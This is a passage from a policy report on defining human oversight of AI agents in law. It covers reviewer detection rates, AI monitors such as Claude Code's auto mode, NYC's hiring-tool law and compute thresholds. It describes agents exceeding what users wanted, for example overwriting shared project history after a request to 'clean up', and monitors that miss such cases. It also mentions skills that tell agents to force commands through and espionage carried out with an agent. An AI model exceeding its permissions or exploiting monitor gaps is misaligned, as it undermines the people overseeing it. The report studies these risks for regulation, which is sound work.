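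The same study covered agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent), 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because its own model classified the calls and sometimes wrongly classified them as having human involvement. The company also could not see any review that customers carried out later in their own systems. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

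People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its other actions closely. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, from August and September 2026, covered seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. A company could truthfully report that its staff review all of an agent's code even if nobody looks closely at the commands it runs.

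Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also skipped close review more often than other developers did. The survey used self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it can't show what caused these differences. But it gives little support to the idea that warning staff is enough to ensure good oversight.

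The survey also suggests that two employees using the same software for the same kind of task may supervise it very differently, which a single autonomy rating for the product would hide. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many companies could not calculate any of the measures above unless the software keeps its own records.

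### Experiments on over-reliance

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they oversee the agent, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to disagree when they have something substantial to consider.

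Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding study by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Reviewers who approved or rejected all 1,200 actions in the worked example but caught only 13.6% of faults would stop fewer faults than reviewers who checked 40% of the actions properly. The 13.6% figure may not apply to everyone. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a programmer might pay more attention to a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check. But low stakes alone would not explain why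 people got worse within a session as the requests accumulated.

People can also miss errors when they are looking for them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Asking reviewers how sure they are, or counting their checks, would therefore not show whether their oversight is effective. Nor would a correct final result, because the agent may have made no mistakes.

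This may be partly because people use shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the reviewer matters most, which is when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

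*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports another experiment, on 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The assistance therefore had no clear effect, good or bad, on how well people spotted the model's errors, which lawmakers want human reviewers to catch.

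Most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A legislature should therefore be cautious about copying a detection rate from any of them into a statute. It would do better to require companies to test their reviewers on the work those reviewers actually do.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

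Measuring people is expensive, and a regulator may want a rough answer before anyone uses the system. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose reading the code that connects a model to its tools and to its user. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- Actions: whether the agent can only converse, can use certain tools, or can run any code.
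- Environment: how far the developer has closed it off from the internet and the computer it runs on.
- Orchestration: whether the sequence of steps is fixed, flexible within limits, or open-ended.
- Human involvement: whether the agent always consults the user, does so only about when to finish, or never does.
- Observability: whether the user gets explanations or a dashboard, only logs, or nothing.

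Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They concluded that eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. Their ratings agreed reasonably well overall (0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was similar for human involvement (0.65) but poor for actions (0.30), partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess from the code.

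In AutoGen, human involvement depends largely on one setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An inspector can find it in minutes, and "never" is good evidence that nobody approves the agent's steps, but "always" is weaker evidence that somebody does. When the developer has set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay if the user doesn't respond. In Baum and Laux's terms, that changes approval into monitoring. An application may also consult its user through one agent while several others work unsupervised.

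An inspector who reads only a product's original code can misjudge how much oversight it has, because much of what determines oversight is outside the code. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines "skills", files of instructions that users add to an agent. Some skills loosen human oversight, for instance by telling the agent to add an option that forces a command through. Users also change their own settings. Claude Code is written to ask for approval, but Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

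Feng and colleagues agree that code does not show how users and agents interact, and propose testing the agent with a person on standby. In the first round, the agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, the person starts giving approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

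This test has a serious drawback as a legal trigger because it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much it gets. The version of Claude that ran Anthropic's vending machine at a loss would have needed a lot of help to succeed, so the test would have rated its autonomy as low even though it set prices by itself. Like Uber's reading of California's law on self-driving cars, the test would make the least reliable systems look the most closely supervised.

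### Whether an AI monitor counts

Anthropic offers "auto mode" as an alternative to permission requests. A second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. If a law measured oversight by counting human approvals, this routine software update would have sharply reduced the measured oversight of many customers' agents without the customers deciding anything.

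The update may also have made them safer. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Auto mode does less well on mistakes that are harder to recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers the system better than having no checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

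An AI monitor is not human oversight in the ordinary meaning of the words, however well it performs, and the statutes discussed so far refer to human oversight, intervention or involvement. A drafter who borrows an autonomy scale has to be careful, because Feng and colleagues define a "user" as either a person or another AI system. An agent that consulted a second agent at every step could therefore rank as closely supervised with no person present. Safin and Balta hold that giving a person's part of the work to another agent increases autonomy, which suits a legal trigger better.

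When the monitor wrongly allows an action, no person has had a chance to stop it. If "human oversight" means oversight of the harmful act itself, as it probably does in California's SB 53, that action had none. A company could reply that people are still in charge because they write the monitor's rules and handle the cases it refers to them, but this is true only of the referred cases. In auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer method after a block, and the system returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

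Treating the monitor as human oversight would also make the trigger easy to avoid, since a company could add a cheap model that approves nearly everything. It would be better to record human review and automated checks separately, and to test both with planted errors. A regulator could then credit a good monitor as a safeguard without counting it as human oversight.

People still have a lot to do in such an arrangement. Suppose auto mode's 89% catch rate and 0.4% false alarm rate applied to the agent in the worked example. This is optimistic, because the rates come from different tests. The monitor would block about 22 of the 25 faulty actions and about 5 sound ones. The two reviewers could check all 27 in about 40 minutes and spend the rest of the day examining a sample of the actions the monitor had allowed. Without that sample, they could not tell whether the monitor had started to miss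 a new kind of fault.

Someone also has to say clearly what the agent may do. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, and the agent might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better monitor might prompt the user to clarify the request, but only a person can consent. For irreversible actions, a statute could require the consent to name the specific action, and an inspector could then check the consent against the agent's log.

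## Deciding who classifies the system and on what proof

The company that would owe the duties usually collects the evidence about oversight and decides what it means for a system's legal status. It knows the most about how it supervises the system, but it also has the strongest reason to overstate that supervision. New York City has relied on this arrangement since 2023 for software that helps employers choose whom to hire, and several teams have since checked how well it works.

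### What the developer cannot see

Suppose two employers license the same program for scoring job applications. At the first, a recruiter reads each application before looking at the score and often disagrees with it. The second automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, and nobody reads those applications. The developer may not know that the two employers use the program differently.

Developers of AI agents have the same problem. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic accepts that the right balance between autonomy and oversight "varies dramatically across scenarios". It also reports that model providers have "limited visibility" into how their customers build agents. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of a customer's separate requests belong together, let alone whether an employee approved the resulting actions in the customer's own software.

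A developer could collect more data from its customers, but a bank or hospital may refuse to share its internal approvals.

The company using the system also lacks some of the evidence. New York's law puts its duties on employers, who know how much they rely on a score. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of that law, points out that employers and their auditors typically have no access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software. Whichever company a legislature chooses will therefore not have all the evidence.

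### When to classify

A law can classify a system by its design, intended use or actual use, or only after something goes wrong. The choice largely determines who holds the evidence.

| Basis | Example | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | US exemption for medical software | Code, default settings, what the reviewer sees on screen | Developer |
| Intended use | EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Instructions, contracts, marketing | Developer, though some of it is public |
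| Actual use | New York's hiring-tool law | Procedures, logs, reviewers' caseloads | Company using the system |
| Incident | California's SB 53, after a disaster | Logs, messages, witnesses | Developer, user and victims |

A developer can classify a product by its design or intended use before selling it, and that classification applies to every customer. This makes the law predictable, but it treats careful and careless employers alike. Classifying products by actual use distinguishes between them, but it requires thousands of separate judgments, which can quickly go out of date.

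If a system is classified after an incident, investigators know which action caused the harm and can ask whether anyone was watching it. But by then it is too late for duties meant to prevent the harm, such as testing. Knowing the outcome may also make a review that seemed adequate at the time look careless. The evidence may be gone too, for instance if a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer notices the fraud after 60. Classifying at this stage therefore suits duties to report incidents or pay compensation better than duties to take safety precautions.

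### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check each year how the tool's results differ by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be.

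As quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation "is used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, "substantially assist" could include any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The city's enforcement agency adopted a narrower meaning in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, the law applies only if the employer:

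1. relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The department said it changed the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

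The second condition is easy to get around. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a decision, and an interview and references 30% each, the law applies. If the employer cuts the score to 33% and raises the interview to 34% and the references to 33%, it doesn't. An employer could also use two programs worth 35% each and an interview worth 30%. Neither score outweighs every other criterion, so on a literal reading neither program is covered, although software determines 70% of the result. Many recruiters also weigh the criteria in their heads and have no percentages to show an inspector.

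The rule does stop employers from avoiding an audit on the ground that their tool does not make the final hiring decision. In the department's example, an employer that uses a tool only to screen applications early on still needs an audit. A careful final interview does not help applicants whom the software has already excluded.

### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for over a year, found audits for only about 2% of Fortune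 500 companies.

These figures look like mass disobedience, but they don't establish it. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool is outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have sent its notices by email or post; or
- have posted the documents where nobody can find them.

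Some employers that do not visibly comply are violating the law and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate how many break the law because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

The employers' answers suggest that self-classification explains a good deal. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may all have been right. One other company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that counting audits would not reveal. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so a posted audit does not prove that the law applies.

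Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because an applicant could use them in a discrimination lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare a group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US agencies generally suspect discrimination. This fits the auditors' account, though fairer tools would produce the same pattern.

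### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

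The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the state's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Because all 32 had published audits, neither review could reveal an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply and published nothing, which is the main danger of self-classification. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether tools were covered.

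In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this, and had received few complaints about the law. But few complaints are weak evidence of compliance here, because a rejected applicant usually cannot see that a program scored them, let alone whether the employer gave the score more weight than the interview.

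In its response to the audit, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and agreed to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those recommendations were the most likely to reach employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

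Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has a larger budget, more staff and a division for data analysis, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Even with these resources, inspectors will find it hard to check a classification that an employer never wrote down.

Other legislatures have kept the same kind of trigger. Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This test is much easier to check, but it would give both employers in the earlier example the same duties, even though the first reads the applications.

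### The cheap reviewer

A token reviewer can cost much less than a fine. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications a month and pays someone $40 an hour to glance at each score for 15 seconds. The work takes a little over eight hours a month and costs about $4,000 a year. The maximum penalty for a single violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, so three days at the maximum would exceed the reviewer's annual cost.

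The reviewer may then take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

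One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. They made errors, but the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over, which is easy to overlook when the crash is described as pilot error. Human error was also the focus after the fatal crash in Tempe, where the test driver was convicted and Uber was not charged.

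An oversight trigger can make this problem worse. A company that hires a reviewer mainly to change its legal position has a reason to give that person formal authority but no time to use it. The reviewer's name then appears in the log beside every bad decision. A statute could at least provide that a reviewer's approval never reduces the company's own liability. It could also protect reviewers from penalties for missing errors under conditions they could not change, unless they acted recklessly.

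### Whether good oversight is possible

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies that adopt the algorithms to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the agency adopted the algorithm.

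Green was writing about laws that require oversight, but the argument is stronger against laws that use it as a trigger. A company that meets an oversight requirement with a reviewer who catches nothing must still comply with the law's other duties. Under a trigger, the same reviewer could exempt the company from all of them.

Others think the failures come from poor conditions that employers and designers can change. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), hold that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, understanding of the situation and self-control, and has intentions that fit the role. The system's design, the choice of person and the working environment can help or hinder oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* agrees with much of Green's diagnosis, arguing that overseeing agents degrades the overseer,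 but it also proposes design measures to support people's attention and understanding. It finds that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, and argues that developers and the businesses deploying agents should share it.

The disagreement is mostly about how much better reviewers would do under better conditions. Where a person has to approve a long series of similar requests, the evidence so far favours Green. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they reviewed. It is less clear how a reviewer would do with few cases, good information and real power to refuse. A drafter doesn't have to settle this in general, because a statute can demand evidence, as Green does, from any company that wants its own oversight to count.

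### Making the company prove it

The most direct approach is to presume that a system is covered unless the company shows that its human oversight is adequate. Similarly, California's labour law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business proves certain facts about the worker's independence. Under New York City's Local Law 144, when an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the law covers its system. With a presumption, an employer that offered no evidence would owe the duties.

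A presumption achieves little if the regulator does not know the system exists. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. Requiring employers that think they are exempt to register that claim would help even more, and the EU already requires this of providers relying on Article 6(3). In a one-page statement, the employer could name the tool, describe how it uses the output and identify who reviews it. An inspector could pick statements to check, and a false one would be a violation in itself.

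The burden would be heaviest for small businesses. A shop with ten employees needs much the same evidence as a company with a thousand, but spreads the cost over fewer decisions. It might stop using the software or accept duties it shouldn't owe. A legislature could let small firms rely on a form of oversight that the developer has tested, as long as they use it unchanged and keep the reviewer's caseload below a stated limit.

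The company also needs records to support its claim. The EU AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For oversight, a useful log would show what the reviewer saw, when they decided and whether they changed the result. Such a log is cheap to store, but it also records an employee's work minute by minute. A manager could use it to make reviewers work faster, which would weaken the oversight that the log is supposed to prove.

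A law could forbid employers to use these logs to set pay or discipline staff, and could require the logs to replace names with codes that only an inspector may link to a person. The codes would make it harder for the employer to identify a reviewer who never reads anything. The logs would also contain applicants' personal data, so keeping them for longer would increase the harm from a data breach.

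Tests with planted errors give better evidence than logs. Airports already run such tests, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A small business would have difficulty running enough of them. If it makes 20 decisions a week and plants one error for every 20 real cases, it needs 50 weeks to plant 50 errors, and even that is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

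Small firms could pool their results. Local Law 144 already lets employers share a bias audit if each contributes data from its own use of the tool. But a pooled test would reveal little about any one firm, because reviewers differ so much. Testing also involves deceiving employees, so an employer should tell them that tests take place, though not when. The employer has to remove each planted application before it takes an interview slot from a real applicant.

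A system's classification must also change when its use does. Article 25 of the AI Act gives a provider's duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, but it does not address a company that keeps the purpose and stops supervising the system. An oversight trigger would need its own list of events that require a new assessment, such as switching off approvals, giving an agent access to payments or raising reviewers' caseloads by half. Developers would have to warn customers before changing a default setting that affects oversight.

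Each new assessment costs money, and a system with one trained reviewer could become covered whenever that person went on holiday. A short grace period would deal with brief absences. A statute could also keep a system covered for a year after its oversight lapses, to stop companies from moving in and out of coverage.

A legislature could borrow an anti-avoidance clause from tax law. Britain's 2013 general anti-abuse rule lets the tax authority counteract arrangements that cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. An equivalent clause for AI could disregard a human step that a company added mainly to escape its duties and that has no real effect on the results.

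Such a clause covers avoidance methods that the drafters did not foresee, but it makes the law less predictable. Motive is also hard to prove, and a small firm that hires its first reviewer in good faith after reading the statute might appear to be avoiding the law. Blocking each known method individually is safer where possible. New York could count all software scores together, which would cover the employer with two programs that count for 35% each. California's driving rules now expressly rule out Uber's argument, and ESMA disregards a trader's approval altogether.

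### Fair notice

If a law carries penalties, any of these tests can be only so vague. The American vagueness doctrine requires laws to be understandable and protects people from arbitrary enforcement. For example, officials who can read "meaningful oversight" in two ways can choose whom to punish.

But courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. It also considered civil penalties less serious than criminal ones, and noted that a law is less likely to be unfair if it punishes only those who knew what they were doing. A statute with civil fines for running agents without "meaningful human oversight" would therefore probably survive a claim that it is too vague to enforce against anyone.

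A particular fine would be easier to challenge. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's decisions against two networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice of its stricter indecency policy before their broadcasts. A regulator would risk the same result if it announced for the first time in a penalty notice that 15 seconds per application was not meaningful review.

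Guidance published in advance can give employers the notice that a vague statute does not. The New York department's three-part rule lets an employer check its scoring sheet against a definite test, which the phrase "substantially assist" alone did not. It also shows employers exactly how far to reduce a score's weight to avoid being covered. Paired examples of covered and uncovered systems, like those the FDA gives for medical software, would explain the test's purpose as well as its limits.

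A safe harbour offers more protection, because a company that meets its conditions cannot be penalised. American health privacy rules are a useful model. They let an organisation treat medical records as anonymous if it removes 18 listed identifiers, or if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A small clinic can follow the list, while a research institute with unusual data can pay for an expert. Removing the listed identifiers does not protect an organisation that actually knows the remaining information could identify someone.

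For oversight, the list could require that reviewers have information from outside the system, have the power to refuse, handle a caseload below a published limit and have recently passed a test with planted errors. Companies that don't meet these requirements could use other evidence to prove that their oversight works. A company that knew its reviewer was approving everything unread would lose the protection. The main risk is that companies would treat the caseload limit as a target, so a regulator would have to lower it if detection rates fell.

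Companies may also need some protection when they disclose poor results. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers whose published audits revealed unequal results, so an employer's lawyers could reasonably prefer not to publish. Companies would have the same reason to withhold poor results from planted-error tests. A law could waive regulatory fines for a company that reports a poor result and promptly corrects it, while still allowing people harmed before the correction to sue and use the result as evidence. Companies would still have some reasons to withhold results, but broader protection would take evidence away from the people the law is meant to protect.

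## Combining oversight with other triggers, or replacing it

Proving how well people supervise a system takes tests, logs and inspectors, so a legislature may prefer a trigger that is easier to prove. Current laws and proposals include five alternatives: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, what the model can do in tests, its area of use, and its power to take consequential or irreversible actions. Each is easier to establish than human oversight in at least some cases, but each misses some dangers.

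| Trigger | What it measures | When a company knows | An easy way to avoid it | Danger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Effort spent on making the model | Roughly, before training | Train more efficiently | Capable models that took less computation |
| Revenue | Size of the developer | After the accounting year | Give the model away | A dangerous model from a small company |
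| Tested capability | What the model can do | After at least some training | Test it badly | Accidents with weaker models |
| Area of use | The job someone gives the system | Before deployment | Describe the job differently | Unlisted uses and deliberate misuse |
| Power to act | What the system can change, and whether anyone can undo it | Before deployment, until permissions change | Leave the last step to a person | Harmful advice |
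| Human oversight | What people check and can stop | During use | Hire a token reviewer | Misuse by the supervisor |

### Why 10^26 operations misses capable models

Recent models weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that staying under a computation threshold generally means building a less risky model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the point at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

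California's method of counting operations does not explain the shortfall. SB 53 counts operations from later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the original training run, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. But Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

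Anthropic is probably still a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because a company qualifies by training just one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. However, the statute's main duties concern frontier models. Anthropic would not owe a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable, and harm from that model would not count as a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone was supervising it.

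According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

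A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027 and less than the new threshold by 2029. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would also bring in more small companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

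Someone must also have the power to lower the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the regulator raise the threshold of 10^26 but not lower it. The bill would direct the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because those advances are the main reason to lower the threshold.

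Computation is still useful as a first filter, but a model below the threshold is no longer necessarily behind the frontier.

### Why revenue does not repair the threshold

SB 53's revenue test, $500 million in the previous calendar year, applies only to developers that have already crossed the threshold of 10^26 training operations, so it can only reduce the number of companies with the heaviest duties. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained each of its models with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer.

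Replacing "and" with "or" would cover that company, but revenue would still be a poor guide to danger. A revenue test does not distinguish a company's most dangerous model from its customer-service chatbot. It also misses a new laboratory that has built a dangerous model but sold little, or one that gives its model away. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose first product succeeds in February may not meet it until the following January.

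The FRONTIER Act adds spending to the test. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Spending is a better early sign than revenue, because laboratories usually spend heavily before they sell anything. But the bill requires both, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion without making a sale would not count as large.

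Revenue is more useful for deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty. An annual outside audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in sales but could ruin a small one. Anthropic's proposal uses size this way by applying the lower computation threshold only to large developers, which partly answers Sacks's objection.

### Capability, area of use and power to act

A capability trigger is based directly on what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network, which a computation threshold is meant to predict. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Such a duty depends on how the models are tested. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of independent attempts, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once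 in three attempts, but an 87% chance in 100. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can stop testing early, so a statute would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools available and who runs the test.

One cheaper measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. A developer can measure it before training ends, and it reflects efficiency improvements that a count of operations does not. However, Kaplan points out that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity.

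A capability trigger also misses accidents with ordinary models. An agent needs no expertise to delete a customer database if it has the password. A trigger based on area of use can cover that agent if, for example, it is used in a hospital, and the hospital knows the trigger applies before switching the agent on.

But organisations can describe their uses in ways that avoid the trigger. California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. All 198 that replied said no. *SB 833* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) calls this "difficult to reconcile" with the broad and growing use of AI in state agencies. Some bodies may have said no because their software only advised staff, although the definition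 includes systems that assist.

The power to take consequential actions is easier to inspect, because it depends largely on permissions. An inspector can see whether an agent can send money, delete records or open a valve, and whether anyone could reverse the result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on 12 aspects of risk, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and the scale of possible harm. A 3 on any of them puts the agent in the highest tier. Averaging the scores would hide a single 3, because an agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else averages only about 1.2.

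In this framework, human approval of every action lowers an agent's autonomy score but does not cancel a 3 for irreversibility, so adding a token reviewer cannot move a dangerous agent out of the top tier. But the rule that a single 3 makes an agent high risk also makes the framework too broad for a statute. It would cover an agent that sorts staff suggestions with nobody watching, because that agent would score 3 for autonomy.

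If a trigger depends on an agent's power to act, a company can try to avoid it by splitting a task, so that one agent prepares a payment and another sends it. Liu and colleagues deal with this by giving the whole group the tier of its riskiest member. An agent that has no power to act but persuades a person to do so is harder to deal with, as is a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, since it needs no permissions to do that.

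### The case for leaving oversight out

Human supervision does not remove a model's dangerous capabilities. If a model can design a pathogen, a careful supervisor at one company cannot stop other users, or a thief who copies the model's weights, from using it to do so. Developers also have to test for such capabilities and secure the weights before they know how customers will supervise the model. Making those duties depend on oversight would delay them until developers knew, possibly after the harm had occurred.

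The supervisor may also be the one misusing the system. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 targets. Liu and colleagues report that the agent carried out around 80 to 90% of the attack by itself. If the group had approved every command, the attack would have been slower but still espionage. A law that relaxed its duties for closely supervised agents would then relax them for this group's agent too, unless it counted only supervisors trying to prevent harm.

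Such a qualification is possible but hard for a developer to apply. An employee testing a bank's defences and a criminal attacking the bank may approve the same commands. The developer can see that somebody approved them but may not know why.

Even well-meaning supervisors may miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and a company can change its reviewers at any time. A legislature that cares mainly about catastrophic misuse therefore has good reason to use capability rather than oversight as its trigger.

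### The case for keeping it

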